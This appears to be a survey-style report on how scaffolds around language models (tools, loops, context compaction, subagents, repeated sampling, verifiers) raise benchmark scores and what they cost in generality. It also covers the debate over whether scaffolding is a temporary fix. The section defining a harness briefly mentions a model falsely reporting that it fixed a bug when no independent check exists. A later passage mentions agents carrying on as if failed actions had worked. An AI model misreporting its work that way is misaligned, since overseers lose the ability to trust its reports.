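# Scaffolded AI Systems and General-Purpose Models: When Scaffolding Substitutes for Capability and What It Costs in Generality

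## What a scaffold is and what it means to substitute for capability

A scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into a system that can carry out tasks. It consists of the standing instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, the memory of earlier steps, and the program that runs the model repeatedly until the work ends. Many authors call the same software a "harness". The model is the trained network, such as a version of GPT or Claude. Anthropic's documentation describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

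Developers can make an AI system do more by training a better model or by improving the software around the model they already have. Improving the software requires no training run, and in some tests it lets a small model outperform a larger one. But the system may not have become more capable in general, because software written for one kind of task may do little for another.

### A bare model and a bug

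A bare model takes in text and returns text, with one response per prompt. It has no memory between calls and no loop, according to Hugging Face's glossary for newcomers to the field, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, built from 2,294 bug repairs and small feature requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each task gives the system the whole codebase and a description of the problem, about 195 words long on average. The system must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. A script applies the patch and runs the project's tests. The task counts as solved if all the tests pass, including at least one that failed before the repair.

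A programmer would look for the right file, read it, change a few lines, run the tests and try again if they failed. A bare model cannot take any of these steps, and the first obstacle is the length of the code. The average codebase in the benchmark has 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, far more than would fit in the tested models' context windows, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. Jimenez and colleagues therefore had a search program pick out files whose words matched the bug description, pasted those files into the prompt, and asked for a patch in a single attempt. Claude 2, the best of the models they first tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

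Poor search explains part of that figure. In almost half of the cases, the search program, limited to 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), found none of the files that needed changing. But even when given exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of cases. It had a single attempt and could not open another file, run a test or see an error message. Those models are long out of date, and a current one would write far better patches under the same limits, but no model can run a test if all it can do is output text.

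*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. A tool is a function that the software can run when the model's output calls for it, such as a command in a shell (the text interface to a computer's operating system). If the model's response contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the response is a final message with no tool call.

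For the bug, the sequence might be to search for the function that the description mentions, open the file, change four lines, run the tests, read the failure, change a fifth line, run the tests again, and stop. Codex sends the whole history again with each call, so the prompt grows at every step, and a run with hundreds of tool calls can exhaust the context window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a step called context compaction.

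### Where the scaffold begins and ends

In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a system to count as a harness: a loop, tools, management of what enters the context window, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys, such as a time limit or an automatic check. Macedo argues for each condition by considering what happens without it. Without the loop, the system answers only once. Without tools, the model cannot see or change the repository. Without context management, old output accumulates and dilutes the useful information. Without an independent control, the model can falsely report that it has fixed a bug, and nothing will catch the error.

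Macedo's definition works for deciding which products are agents, but it is too narrow for comparing scores because it excludes systems that compete on the same tasks. Agentless, for example, has a model locate the fault, repair it and validate the repair in a preset sequence, with no open-ended loop, and *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes its performance on software repair as competitive. For measurement, it is more convenient to count everything outside the model as scaffold, even a one-line prompt template. The bare model is then the limiting case, much as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as a degenerate agent call with one attempt and no external action.

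In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) exclude from the scaffold the model's weights and training data, as well as the target environment, such as the codebase under repair. They concede that the boundary between model and scaffold is not always sharp. Companies now do later rounds of model training inside particular scaffolds, so a scaffold may look good partly because the model is familiar with it.

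The terminology also varies. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and format that the model works from, and "harness" for the program that executes the loop. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction, arguing that running systems keep using the harness to rebuild the scaffolding. Another sense of "harness" causes confusion in papers about benchmarks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the attempts and grades them. Only the agent harness is a scaffold as this report uses the term.

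### Three layers

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) splits a system into the backbone model, scaffolding that is independent of the environment, and scaffolding specific to it. In plainer terms, the two kinds of scaffolding are the general scaffold and the task-specific scaffold. A shell, a file system and generic context management belong to the general scaffold because they are equally useful for repairing a bug, analyzing data or installing a server. Controllers and display layouts designed for one family of tasks belong to the task-specific scaffold.

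Software repair systems cover most of the range. *SWE-MILE* lists mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell; AutoCodeRover, which adds search by class and method; and RepairAgent, which limits the tools available at each stage of a repair. A shell works for anything that runs on a computer, but a sequence of repair stages doesn't help with unrelated tasks such as booking a flight.

Rodionov points out that how heavily an agent relies on its scaffold is separate from how narrow it is, since an agent may depend heavily on a scaffold that is not specific to any environment. Rodionov's own agent could not work without its shell, its saved files and the small program that restarts it, but it runs on visual puzzle games, mazes and command-line work with the same code, prompts and initial tools. It may also write specialised tools for itself during a run, which do not count against its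 generality because the developer did not supply them. An experimenter can therefore measure dependence by removing the scaffold and keeping the task, and generality by keeping the scaffold and changing the task.

The boundary between general and task-specific scaffolding depends partly on how one groups tasks. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka calls a coding harness "task-specific" because it serves software engineering, but someone comparing repairs in a dozen programming languages would call the same harness general. Labels can also mislead. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of models under several scaffolds, note that many of its benchmark-specific scaffolds are quite general in design. It is safer to state which tasks the designer had in mind and then test the scaffold on others.

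### A notation for scores

Let S(m, h, t) be the score of model m with scaffold h on task t, where t may be a single problem or a whole benchmark. The same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so S is an average over repeated runs. Other recent papers use similar notation. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) defines an expected score J(M, H) that researchers try to raise by revising the scaffold H while keeping the model M fixed. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a pair of model and harness in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

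The scaffold gain is the difference that a scaffold makes to a fixed model on a fixed task, measured against a stated reference scaffold h₀:

gain = S(m, h, t) − S(m, h₀, t)

Substitution occurs when a weaker model with the better scaffold at least matches a stronger model with the reference:

S(weak, h, t) ≥ S(strong, h₀, t)

The model and the scaffold can interact, so S is generally not the sum of a separate contribution from each. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction between the two, and the variation between repeated runs. The interaction can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) moved two models from one scaffold, OpenHands, to a leaner one, PI, on a set of hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 fell from 57% to 30%, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 49% to 60%.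 Whether a model counts as "weak" or "strong" therefore depends on the scaffold and the task, and anyone claiming substitution should state which scaffold was used to rank the models.

### How the reference changes the gain

Suppose a developer builds a scaffold for repairing bugs and tries it on two models. The percentages below are invented. A minimal loop lets the model act, see the result and act again, using little more than a shell.

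| Model and task | Single call | Minimal loop | Bug-repair scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, bug repair | 5 | 40 | 55 |
| Strong model, bug repair | 12 | 52 | 58 |
| Weak model, unseen task | 4 | 35 | 38 |

The new scaffold adds 50 points to the weak model's bug-repair score compared with a single call, and 15 points compared with the minimal loop. Both figures are correct, but companies would presumably publicize the larger one.

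The choice of reference also affects what counts as substitution. If the reference is the minimal loop, the strong model scores 52 and the weak model with the new scaffold scores 55, so the scaffold has substituted for the stronger model. With the new scaffold, the strong model scores 58 and leads again. If the reference is the single call, the strong model scores 12 and the weak model in a plain loop scores 40, but this result shows almost nothing about substitution, since the gap is mainly due to the strong model having no way to open a file.

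Published results vary in the same way, depending on the baseline. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a set of search, viewing and editing commands suited to language models and tested them with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The model solved 18.00% with the new interface, 11.00% with a plain shell, and 2.67% when it had only retrieved files and one attempt. The gain is therefore 7 points over the shell or about 15 over retrieval. The paper's introduction gives a gain of 10.7 points, which matches a comparison with a shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt (7.33%), so one worked example in the baseline prompt changes the measured gain by more than three points.

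Gundlach and colleagues apply the same caution to their own results, which they measure against one general-purpose scaffold. They write that many of the other scaffolds would look "comparatively amazing" against a baseline with no tool calls. One remedy is to use a common reference, as the SWE-bench team does when it compares models with a single minimal loop, mini-SWE-agent, that it deliberately does not tune for higher scores. The team still warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the loop are not necessarily comparable, because the two versions turn the model's output into commands in different ways.

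Small differences between scaffolds' scores can be noise. In the tests behind *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), one run over 445 tasks was not enough to reliably detect a difference of less than about 5 points on a single model. The paper recommends publishing a rerun of the same configuration beside every difference between scaffolds. By that 5-point limit, the 3-point difference between 35 and 38 in the bottom row of the table might be noise.

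### The cost in generality

That bottom row shows the cost in generality, which is the part of the gain that disappears on tasks the designer did not have in mind. Compared with the minimal loop, the scaffold gives the weak model 15 more points on bug repair but only 3 more on the unseen task, so four fifths of the gain disappears. Compared with the single call, it gives 50 and 34 more points, so only about a third disappears. The scaffold looks narrow in the first comparison and mostly general in the second because the second also includes the benefits of having any loop at all. If the scaffold lowered the score on the unseen task, the cost would exceed the original gain.

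Subtracting the gain on one task from the gain on another also assumes that a point represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale, which is doubtful near the top. A model that already scores 94% can gain at most 6 more points. Gundlach and colleagues rescale their scores for this reason, and comparisons are easier to trust when baseline scores on the familiar and unfamiliar tasks are similar.

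*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that adding prior knowledge or training data about a task can raise a system's performance on it without affecting its ability to generalise. A task-specific scaffold is one way of adding such knowledge, because the designer works out something about the task and writes it into the program.

A recent experiment shows substitution and specialisation occurring together. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds for a small one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four benchmarks that ask what characters believe or want. Each builder saw a labelled 5% sample of the questions. The small model averaged 0.488 when called directly and 0.763 over 57 runs with the scaffolds. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 when called directly, so the scaffolds substituted for capability when direct calls are the reference.

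Of the 57 scaffolds, 54 used code that identified which benchmark a question came from and sent it to a procedure for that benchmark. On one benchmark, the best of them used rules that determined the answer to every question. The gains carried over to questions the builders had never seen, so the scaffolds did more than store answers. But the new questions came from the same four benchmarks, and the routing code would have no procedure for a fifth benchmark.

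### The questions in dispute

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds affect results. Gundlach and colleagues find that scaffolds account for more of the variation in their data than models do. *What Does a Harness Buy?* finds that swapping one production scaffold for another usually changes about as many outcomes as running the same one twice. Guo and colleagues ask more broadly whether the bottleneck lies in the model, the scaffold, or the coupling between them.

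*Elicitation or Expansion?* takes its title from a related dispute over whether a better scaffold draws out what a model could already do or extends what it can do. The answer affects how long the gains will last. Gundlach and colleagues think a future in which stronger models simply build the tools they need is less likely than one in which scaffolds matter as much or more. It is also unclear how much of a gain remains on unfamiliar tasks or with a different model, and when a scaffold costs less than a stronger model. People who test models for dangerous abilities most need to know how far a score from one scaffold falls short of the best that the same model could reach with another.

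## How a scaffold raises the score of a fixed model

A scaffold can raise a fixed model's score in two ways. Tools, context management, plans, subagents and written skills mostly make each step more likely to succeed, by giving the model the right information and actions that are hard to get wrong. Repeated sampling and retries give the model more attempts at the same odds per step, and the scaffold keeps the attempts that worked. We can use simple probability to work out how much these extra attempts can add and where they stop helping.

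In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and sorted it into seven subsystems, while Guo and colleagues count six responsibilities. The breakdown below covers the parts most likely to change a score and leaves out others, such as permissions and safety controls.

### Tools and their interface

Tools make up for the model's inability to access or change anything outside its prompt. How much they help depends partly on the form of their output, because that output is the model's only information about what the tool did. A search that returns thousands of matches makes the useful one hard to find, and an edit command that prints nothing doesn't show whether the file changed.

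Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent (2024) with first showing experimentally that interface design matters. The search commands that Yang and colleagues designed for it return at most 50 results and prompt the model to narrow its query if there are more. A viewer shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. An edit command replaces a range of lines, but first a linter (a program that finds errors in code without running it) checks the new version. If the edit would break the file, the scaffold discards it, shows the error and prompts the model to try again. Otherwise, the command applies the edit and immediately displays the result.

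With the full interface GPT-4 Turbo had solved 18.0% of 300 bug repairs, and each of these changes to a single part lowered the score:

| Part | Variant | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | No linter | 15.0 |
| Editing | No edit command | 10.3 |
| Search | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7 |
| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3 |
| File viewer | Whole file at once | 12.7 |
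| History | All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0 |
| Prompt | No worked example | 16.3 |

A badly designed tool can be worse than no tool. When the scaffold showed search matches one at a time, as many text editors do, the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context window. Some of the other differences are small, and three points on this test is only nine problems, so the evidence for the edit command is much stronger than the evidence for the linter.

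### Context compaction and memory

Context compaction compensates for the limited context window and for irrelevant text, which can distract a model well before the window is full. SWE-agent uses a very simple version that keeps the model's reasoning and commands but collapses each tool output except the last five into a single line. More elaborate versions save long outputs to files and leave only a path and a short preview in the prompt, or have a model summarise the older part of the run.

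Compaction fails when it removes something that is needed later. A model working from a summary may have no sign that a requirement is missing. Saving the full text to a file is safer because the model can reopen it, but this helps only if the model detects that it needs to.

A bare model keeps nothing between calls. Memory makes up for this with notes, written by the model or the scaffold, that can be read later in the run or in a later session. Codex carries notes from one session to the next, while the smallest scaffold that Barbaste and colleagues examined has only a message list that grows until the run ends. A wrong note can do lasting damage because every later step may rely on it. Evidence on memory as a separate component is thin, but Barbaste and colleagues summarise an experiment on an automatically designed scaffold in which part of the gain was attributed to long-term memory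 and none to the system prompt alone.

### Plans, subagents and written skills

An explicit plan turns the task into a short list of steps that stays in the prompt while the model works. This compensates for the model's tendency to lose track of the goal in long runs. If the model stops updating the list, the prompt will contain an outdated plan, so some scaffolds insert reminders to update it.

The designer can also write the plan into the program. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) did this for bug repair. The program prompts the model to narrow the fault down from files to functions to lines and then to write 40 candidate patches, and it runs tests to choose one. Xia and colleagues argued that the agents of the time easily got lost among the many possible actions and were poor at ignoring misleading feedback, so one early mistake could spoil every later step. On the same 300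 repairs, using GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0%, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at more than three times the cost.

That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of fixed plans. Agentless chose among 40 patches for each bug, while SWE-agent submitted the result of one run, so part of the difference may come from sampling. A program that follows a fixed sequence also cannot go back and revise its diagnosis if the candidate patches fail validation, as *PatchPilot* (2025) points out. The approach is still used where this limitation matters less. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version to train and test a model, because the fixed sequence let training concentrate on writing the patch.

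A subagent receives an assignment and a fresh context, works with a limited set of tools, and returns a report. The main run then has to process only the report, not the dozens of steps behind it. This separation also causes the typical failures, because the subagent lacks the main run's findings unless the assignment includes them, and the main run can't easily verify that a confidently worded report is correct.

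Written skills are instructions for a procedure, such as diagnosing a failed build. They supply know-how that the model lacks or doesn't apply reliably. The prompt lists only each skill's name and a short description, and the model loads the full text when needed, so the context window doesn't fill with advice for other situations. A skill has no effect if the model doesn't recognise that it applies. Nine of the eleven scaffolds in the source-code study support a common file format for skills.

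### Adding components to a minimal scaffold

By 2026 a scaffold with almost none of these components could do well at bug repair. mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python: a loop, one prompt template, one tool (the shell), a message list, and limits on cost and steps. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it scores in the same range on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, as scaffolds a thousand times its size, although the figures come from different models and dates. With Claude 4 Opus, it solved 67.6% of the tasks. The special commands that helped GPT-4 Turbo so much are evidently no longer necessary for a good score on bug repair.

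They may still help on harder ones. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from mini-SWE-agent and added components one at a time. It used the benchmark from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 200 existing programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The system receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. It has no internet access. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, compare the copy's behaviour with the original's.

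Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 200 tasks. The file tools they added let the model read, write and edit files and find them by name pattern. They tried two sets of subagents. The general set followed the usual stages of software development, from requirements and architecture to coding, testing and repair. The task-specific set had one subagent to study the original program's behaviour, one to compare it with the copy, and one to review the submission.

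| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compaction | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning raised both models' scores slightly. Skills helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than Qwen3.7-Max, and general subagents lowered both models' scores. With every component enabled, the scaffold came within about two points of Claude Code and OpenCode, two full products that Hu and colleagues ran on the same tasks.

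The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains from file tools and task-specific subagents, which is 10.48 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 8.00 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benefits of these two components probably overlap in part, and the full version also includes the components that lowered the score on their own. The study tested only single additions and the full set, so it is unclear whether a version with only the helpful components would have scored higher.

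Compaction shortened the runs as well as the prompts, from an average of 104 steps to 62 for Qwen3.7-Max and from 142 to 54 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details that the model still needed. That would also explain why trimming the history helped SWE-agent but hurt here. A successful bug repair with SWE-agent took a median of 12 steps, and old views of a file go out of date as soon as the model edits it. But a model rebuilding a program relies on its early observations of how the original behaves as its specification.

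The gains from subagents seem to depend on where the tool calls go. Extra calls alone don't explain them, since the general set increased tool calls by 51% and 83% for the two models but lowered their scores. For example, on jq, a tool for processing structured data, Qwen3.7-Max in the minimal scaffold ran the original program 133 times to see what it did, learned little about its main functions, and passed 24.7% of the tests. With the full scaffold it ran the original 43 times and passed 68.2%. On calcurse, a text-based calendar, the model made the opposite mistake in the minimal scaffold. It ran the original only 3 times before writing its version, and passed 61.7%. With the full scaffold it ran the original 45 times and passed 75.2%.

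These are the clearest component results available for recent models, but there are reasons for caution. Hu and colleagues capped runs at 300 steps, where the benchmark normally allows 1,000, and switched off the models' extended reasoning. A model that can reason at length before acting might need an explicit plan even less. The scores appear to be average shares of tests passed. Yang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, consider that measure useful only for comparing systems, because one failed test can reflect a fundamental flaw. Most of the differences are also close to the 5-point limit of detection from *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Every effect has the same direction in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the larger ones. The results may not extend far to other models, because the same study found that the benefit of a complex scaffold depends on the strength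 of the model.

### Repeated sampling and selection

Because results vary from run to run, a scaffold can run the model k times on the same problem and select one of the results. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this comes to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. A model that usually fails on a single try will therefore usually produce at least one correct answer in ten tries. But a scaffold that picks one of the ten at random still succeeds only 20% of the time. To reach 89%, it needs a verifier that can recognise a correct answer.

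Researchers call this quantity pass@k. They estimate it from N recorded runs, C of which succeeded, by calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(N−C, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently.

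In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the 300 bug-repair tasks with one try each, and produced at least one correct patch for 56% of them with 250 tries each. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single try. The experiment used the benchmark's own tests to identify the correct patches. Xia and colleagues point out that a developer with a new bug report has no such tests, because nobody has yet written one that triggers the bug.

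Without a good verifier, most of the benefit of repeated sampling disappears. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 tries, and for 98.4% in 10,000. When they chose one answer per problem by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the biggest improvement with any method over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting fails on problems where the model reaches the correct answer only once in a thousand tries.

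A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the scaffold submits the first answer it accepts. With p = 0.2, each try has a 20% chance of being correct and accepted, and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted, so 20/28, or 71%, of submitted answers are correct, however many tries the scaffold makes. Ten tries already give a 69% chance of submitting a correct answer. On a harder problem, with p = 0.02, only 17% of the answers submitted using the same verifier are correct.

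Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming problems. They used each problem's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check whether accepted programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set. Several models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt with any number of tries, because even their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones. When Stroebl and colleagues added a penalty for submitting a wrong program, the best number of tries was often below 10, and for a weak model it was zero if the penalty was high enough.

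Verifiers also reject correct answers. Agentless has the model write its own test for each bug, and for 213 of the 300 bugs it obtained a test that appeared to reproduce the problem. When Xia and colleagues ran those tests on the developers' actual repairs, only 94 passed. Agentless reduces the effect of bad tests by first checking that a patch doesn't break the project's existing tests, and by ignoring the generated test if no patch passes it. With an unlimited budget, false rejections are less serious than false acceptances, because the scaffold can keep sampling until a correct answer passes.

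The formula also assumes that tries are independent, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states explicitly for pass@k. In practice, failures tend to recur on the same tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of tries overall, but has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. Ten tries then produce a correct answer for about 50% of the tasks, not the 89% that the formula gives.

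Recent models show the same clustering. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing an insurance claim, with 20 attempts per task. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts but never solved about 11% of the tasks. If every attempt at every task had had the same 51.7% chance of success, it would almost certainly have solved every task at least once. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, whereas a uniform 66.5% chance would have produced almost no tasks with a perfect record. Extra attempts can help only on tasks that a model solves sometimes but not always.

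### Checking each step and retrying

Choosing among finished runs can't correct a mistake made partway through one. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) notes that a verifier that evaluates only complete runs can't guide the actions within them. A scaffold can guide those actions by having a verifier compare the options at every step, but it then has to generate and score alternatives throughout the run.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If all 20 steps of a task must succeed and each does so 95% of the time, the task succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If a perfect check examines each step and allows one retry, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The task then succeeds with probability 0.9975^20, or about 95%. The model is no better than before, and the scaffold adds only one extra step per run on average.

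Both assumptions behind that figure are optimistic. If the check misses half of the errors, the 95% falls to about 59%. A retry may also be less likely to succeed than the first attempt, because whatever caused the first failure is often still there. In SWE-agent, a model that set out to make an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but once it had failed, its chance dropped to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues found that the odds got worse as failures accumulated. With a perfect check and retries that succeed 57.2% of the time, the 20-step task succeeds about 65% of the time. If the check also misses half of the errors, the task succeeds 48% of the time, which is not much better than with no check.

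In the business tasks, Li and colleagues attributed an average of 80% of failed runs mainly to models not recovering from visible problems (tool errors, unmet preconditions or unsuccessful lookups). Some models carried on as if the action had worked. A scaffold could catch many of these errors by blocking further steps until the model had dealt with them. About 10% of the failures would be harder to catch, because the tool call succeeded but left the records in the wrong state, for instance by updating the wrong customer.

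Retrying also requires a way to undo the first attempt. The sandbox in that experiment restored all records before every new attempt. A coding agent can restore the old version of a file, but a company can't always take back a refund or an email.

### When a scaffold can substitute for a stronger model

The calculations suggest that a scaffold can substitute for a stronger model if the task can be divided into parts that the weaker model can already do, and if something can detect errors in those parts.

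How reliably the model must do each part depends on how many tries it gets. To finish 20 steps with 95% reliability, each step has to succeed about 99.7% of the time. With a perfect check and independent tries, a model that succeeds on 95% of tries needs up to 2 tries per step. At 50% it needs up to 9, at 10% it needs up to 57, and at zero no number is enough. Brown and colleagues gave models from the Pythia family 10,000 tries at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and no model solved any of them. Better tools or a written skill can sometimes let a model do a part it couldn't do before, but sampling and retrying only make more use of abilities it already has.

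Dividing a task limits how much work one error destroys. Suppose the work in the 20-step task can be checked only at the end. Each complete run succeeds 36% of the time, so 95% reliability takes up to seven runs, or 140 steps. If the scaffold can check each step and repeat it once, the same reliability takes at most 40 steps. The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. For 100 steps with a 95% success rate each, the scaffold would need about 500 complete runs to reach 95% reliability, while checking each step and allowing two retries would raise the task's success rate to about 99%. Some tasks are hard to divide this way. For example, a poor decision about a program's structure may not show up as an error in any one file.

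The better a scaffold detects errors, the stronger the model it can replace. According to Stroebl and colleagues, no number of tries will let a weaker model match a stronger one if the stronger model's accuracy on a single try is higher than the weaker model's accuracy among the answers that the verifier accepts. Error detection is close to ideal in formal mathematics, since a proof checker doesn't accept false proofs. Brown and colleagues found that with enough tries Llama-3-8B-Instruct could beat a single attempt by GPT-4o there.

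Error detection also often makes a scaffold more specialised. A proof checker, for example, can't help repair a booking system. In the ProgramBench experiment, the subagent that compared the two programs' behaviour needed a working copy of the finished program, which is available when rebuilding an existing program but not when writing a new one.

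## Three views on what scaffolds are worth

People who build and test AI systems disagree about how much effort a scaffold deserves. Some expect new models to make most scaffolding unnecessary. Others think it will remain a major source of capability and advise companies to invest in it. Some researchers find scaffolds useful but don't count the resulting scores as progress towards general intelligence. Several of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

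### Scaffolding as a temporary fix

The case for waiting rests on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. The cause is the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed have almost no way to improve a system except by adding human knowledge about the problem. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and systems designed around human knowledge often can't use it well.

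Sutton's examples include chess, where a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997 while most researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first, but the gains levelled off, and the knowledge sometimes held back further progress.

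Sutton was writing about AI systems in general, years before anyone built a coding agent around a language model. Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, turned the essay into a more practical rule. In *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 lecture, Chung graphed the performance of two methods against computation. The method with more built-in structure performs better at first but levels off, and the less structured method overtakes it as computation increases. Because the least structured method may not work at all with the computation available today, Chung advised adding the structure that current conditions require and removing it later. Chung thinks researchers are bad at removing structure because they can publish a paper about adding a clever one but get little credit for taking it out.

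Martin (2025) applied this rule to a program that researches a topic on the web and writes a report. In the first version, from late 2024, one model call divided the request into sections, and a set of workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel. Martin avoided tool calls because models handled them unreliably. Models soon got better at calling tools, but the program couldn't benefit because its sequence of steps was fixed. Martin then let the system plan its own research but still had each subagent write its own section, so the reports remained disjointed. The last version, which did all the writing in a single final step, reached the top ten on a public benchmark of research agents. Martin gives no scores for the earlier versions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing structure and how much from better models.

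Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, went further in the 2025 Latent Space podcast *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, saying that "the ideal harness is no harness" and calling harnesses a crutch. When the video game Pokémon became a popular test of models, Brown wanted OpenAI to run its o3 model without a harness, even though o3 would not get far. He accepted a low score and thought the right response was to make the model better at everything and let its Pokémon score rise as a result.

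Brown's main evidence comes from systems that engineers built before reasoning models existed, which called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. The later models reasoned when given the plain question, and Brown says the extra machinery often made their results worse. Brown expects many current scaffolds to go the same way and tells developers not to spend six months on something they may have to throw away six months later. But Brown accepts scaffolds that improve a product today, and some kinds of tools. In a chess test, for example, Brown would let the model call a program that checks whether a move is legal, but not let it take back an illegal move.

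By 2026 some engineers were working this way. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes a cycle in which models absorb parts of the harness into their weights and engineers then delete those parts. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the team says it cut the product's system prompt by 80% for its newest models. The reason resembles Chung's. Some of the old instructions were right in only about 90% of cases. One required the model to always verify changes to a user interface, even when the user wanted just one piece of text replaced. A weak model may need that instruction, but a model with better judgement does worse by following it.

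### Does the bitter lesson apply to scaffolds?

Sutton's argument counts against the task knowledge that designers write into scaffolds, but not against scaffolds as such. He names learning and search as two kinds of method that continue to benefit from more computation, and a scaffold that generates 100 patches and tests each one is searching. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on a talk by Brown, lists search, verification and combining several samples among the ways that reasoning systems use more computation on a problem.

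Computation can make such knowledge redundant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of independent tries, and a perfect verifier picks out any correct answer. A designer then adds a written hint that raises the success rate per try to 30%.

| Tries | Solved without the hint (%) | Solved with the hint (%) | Value of the hint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
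| 4 | 59 | 76 | 17 |
| 10 | 89 | 97 | 8 |
| 20 | 99 | 99.9 | 1 |

The hint is valuable when the system gets only a few tries but hardly matters when it gets 20. If running that many tries becomes practical, the time spent writing the hint will have been mostly wasted.

That result assumes that the model can sometimes solve the problem without help and that the verifier is perfect. With the imperfect verifier from the earlier example, which also accepts 10% of wrong answers, 71% of submitted answers are correct without the hint and 81% with it, however many tries the scaffold makes. Encoded knowledge therefore keeps its value where checking is unreliable, as it is in much ordinary work. A good verifier also often contains task knowledge, since somebody has to decide what the tests should check.

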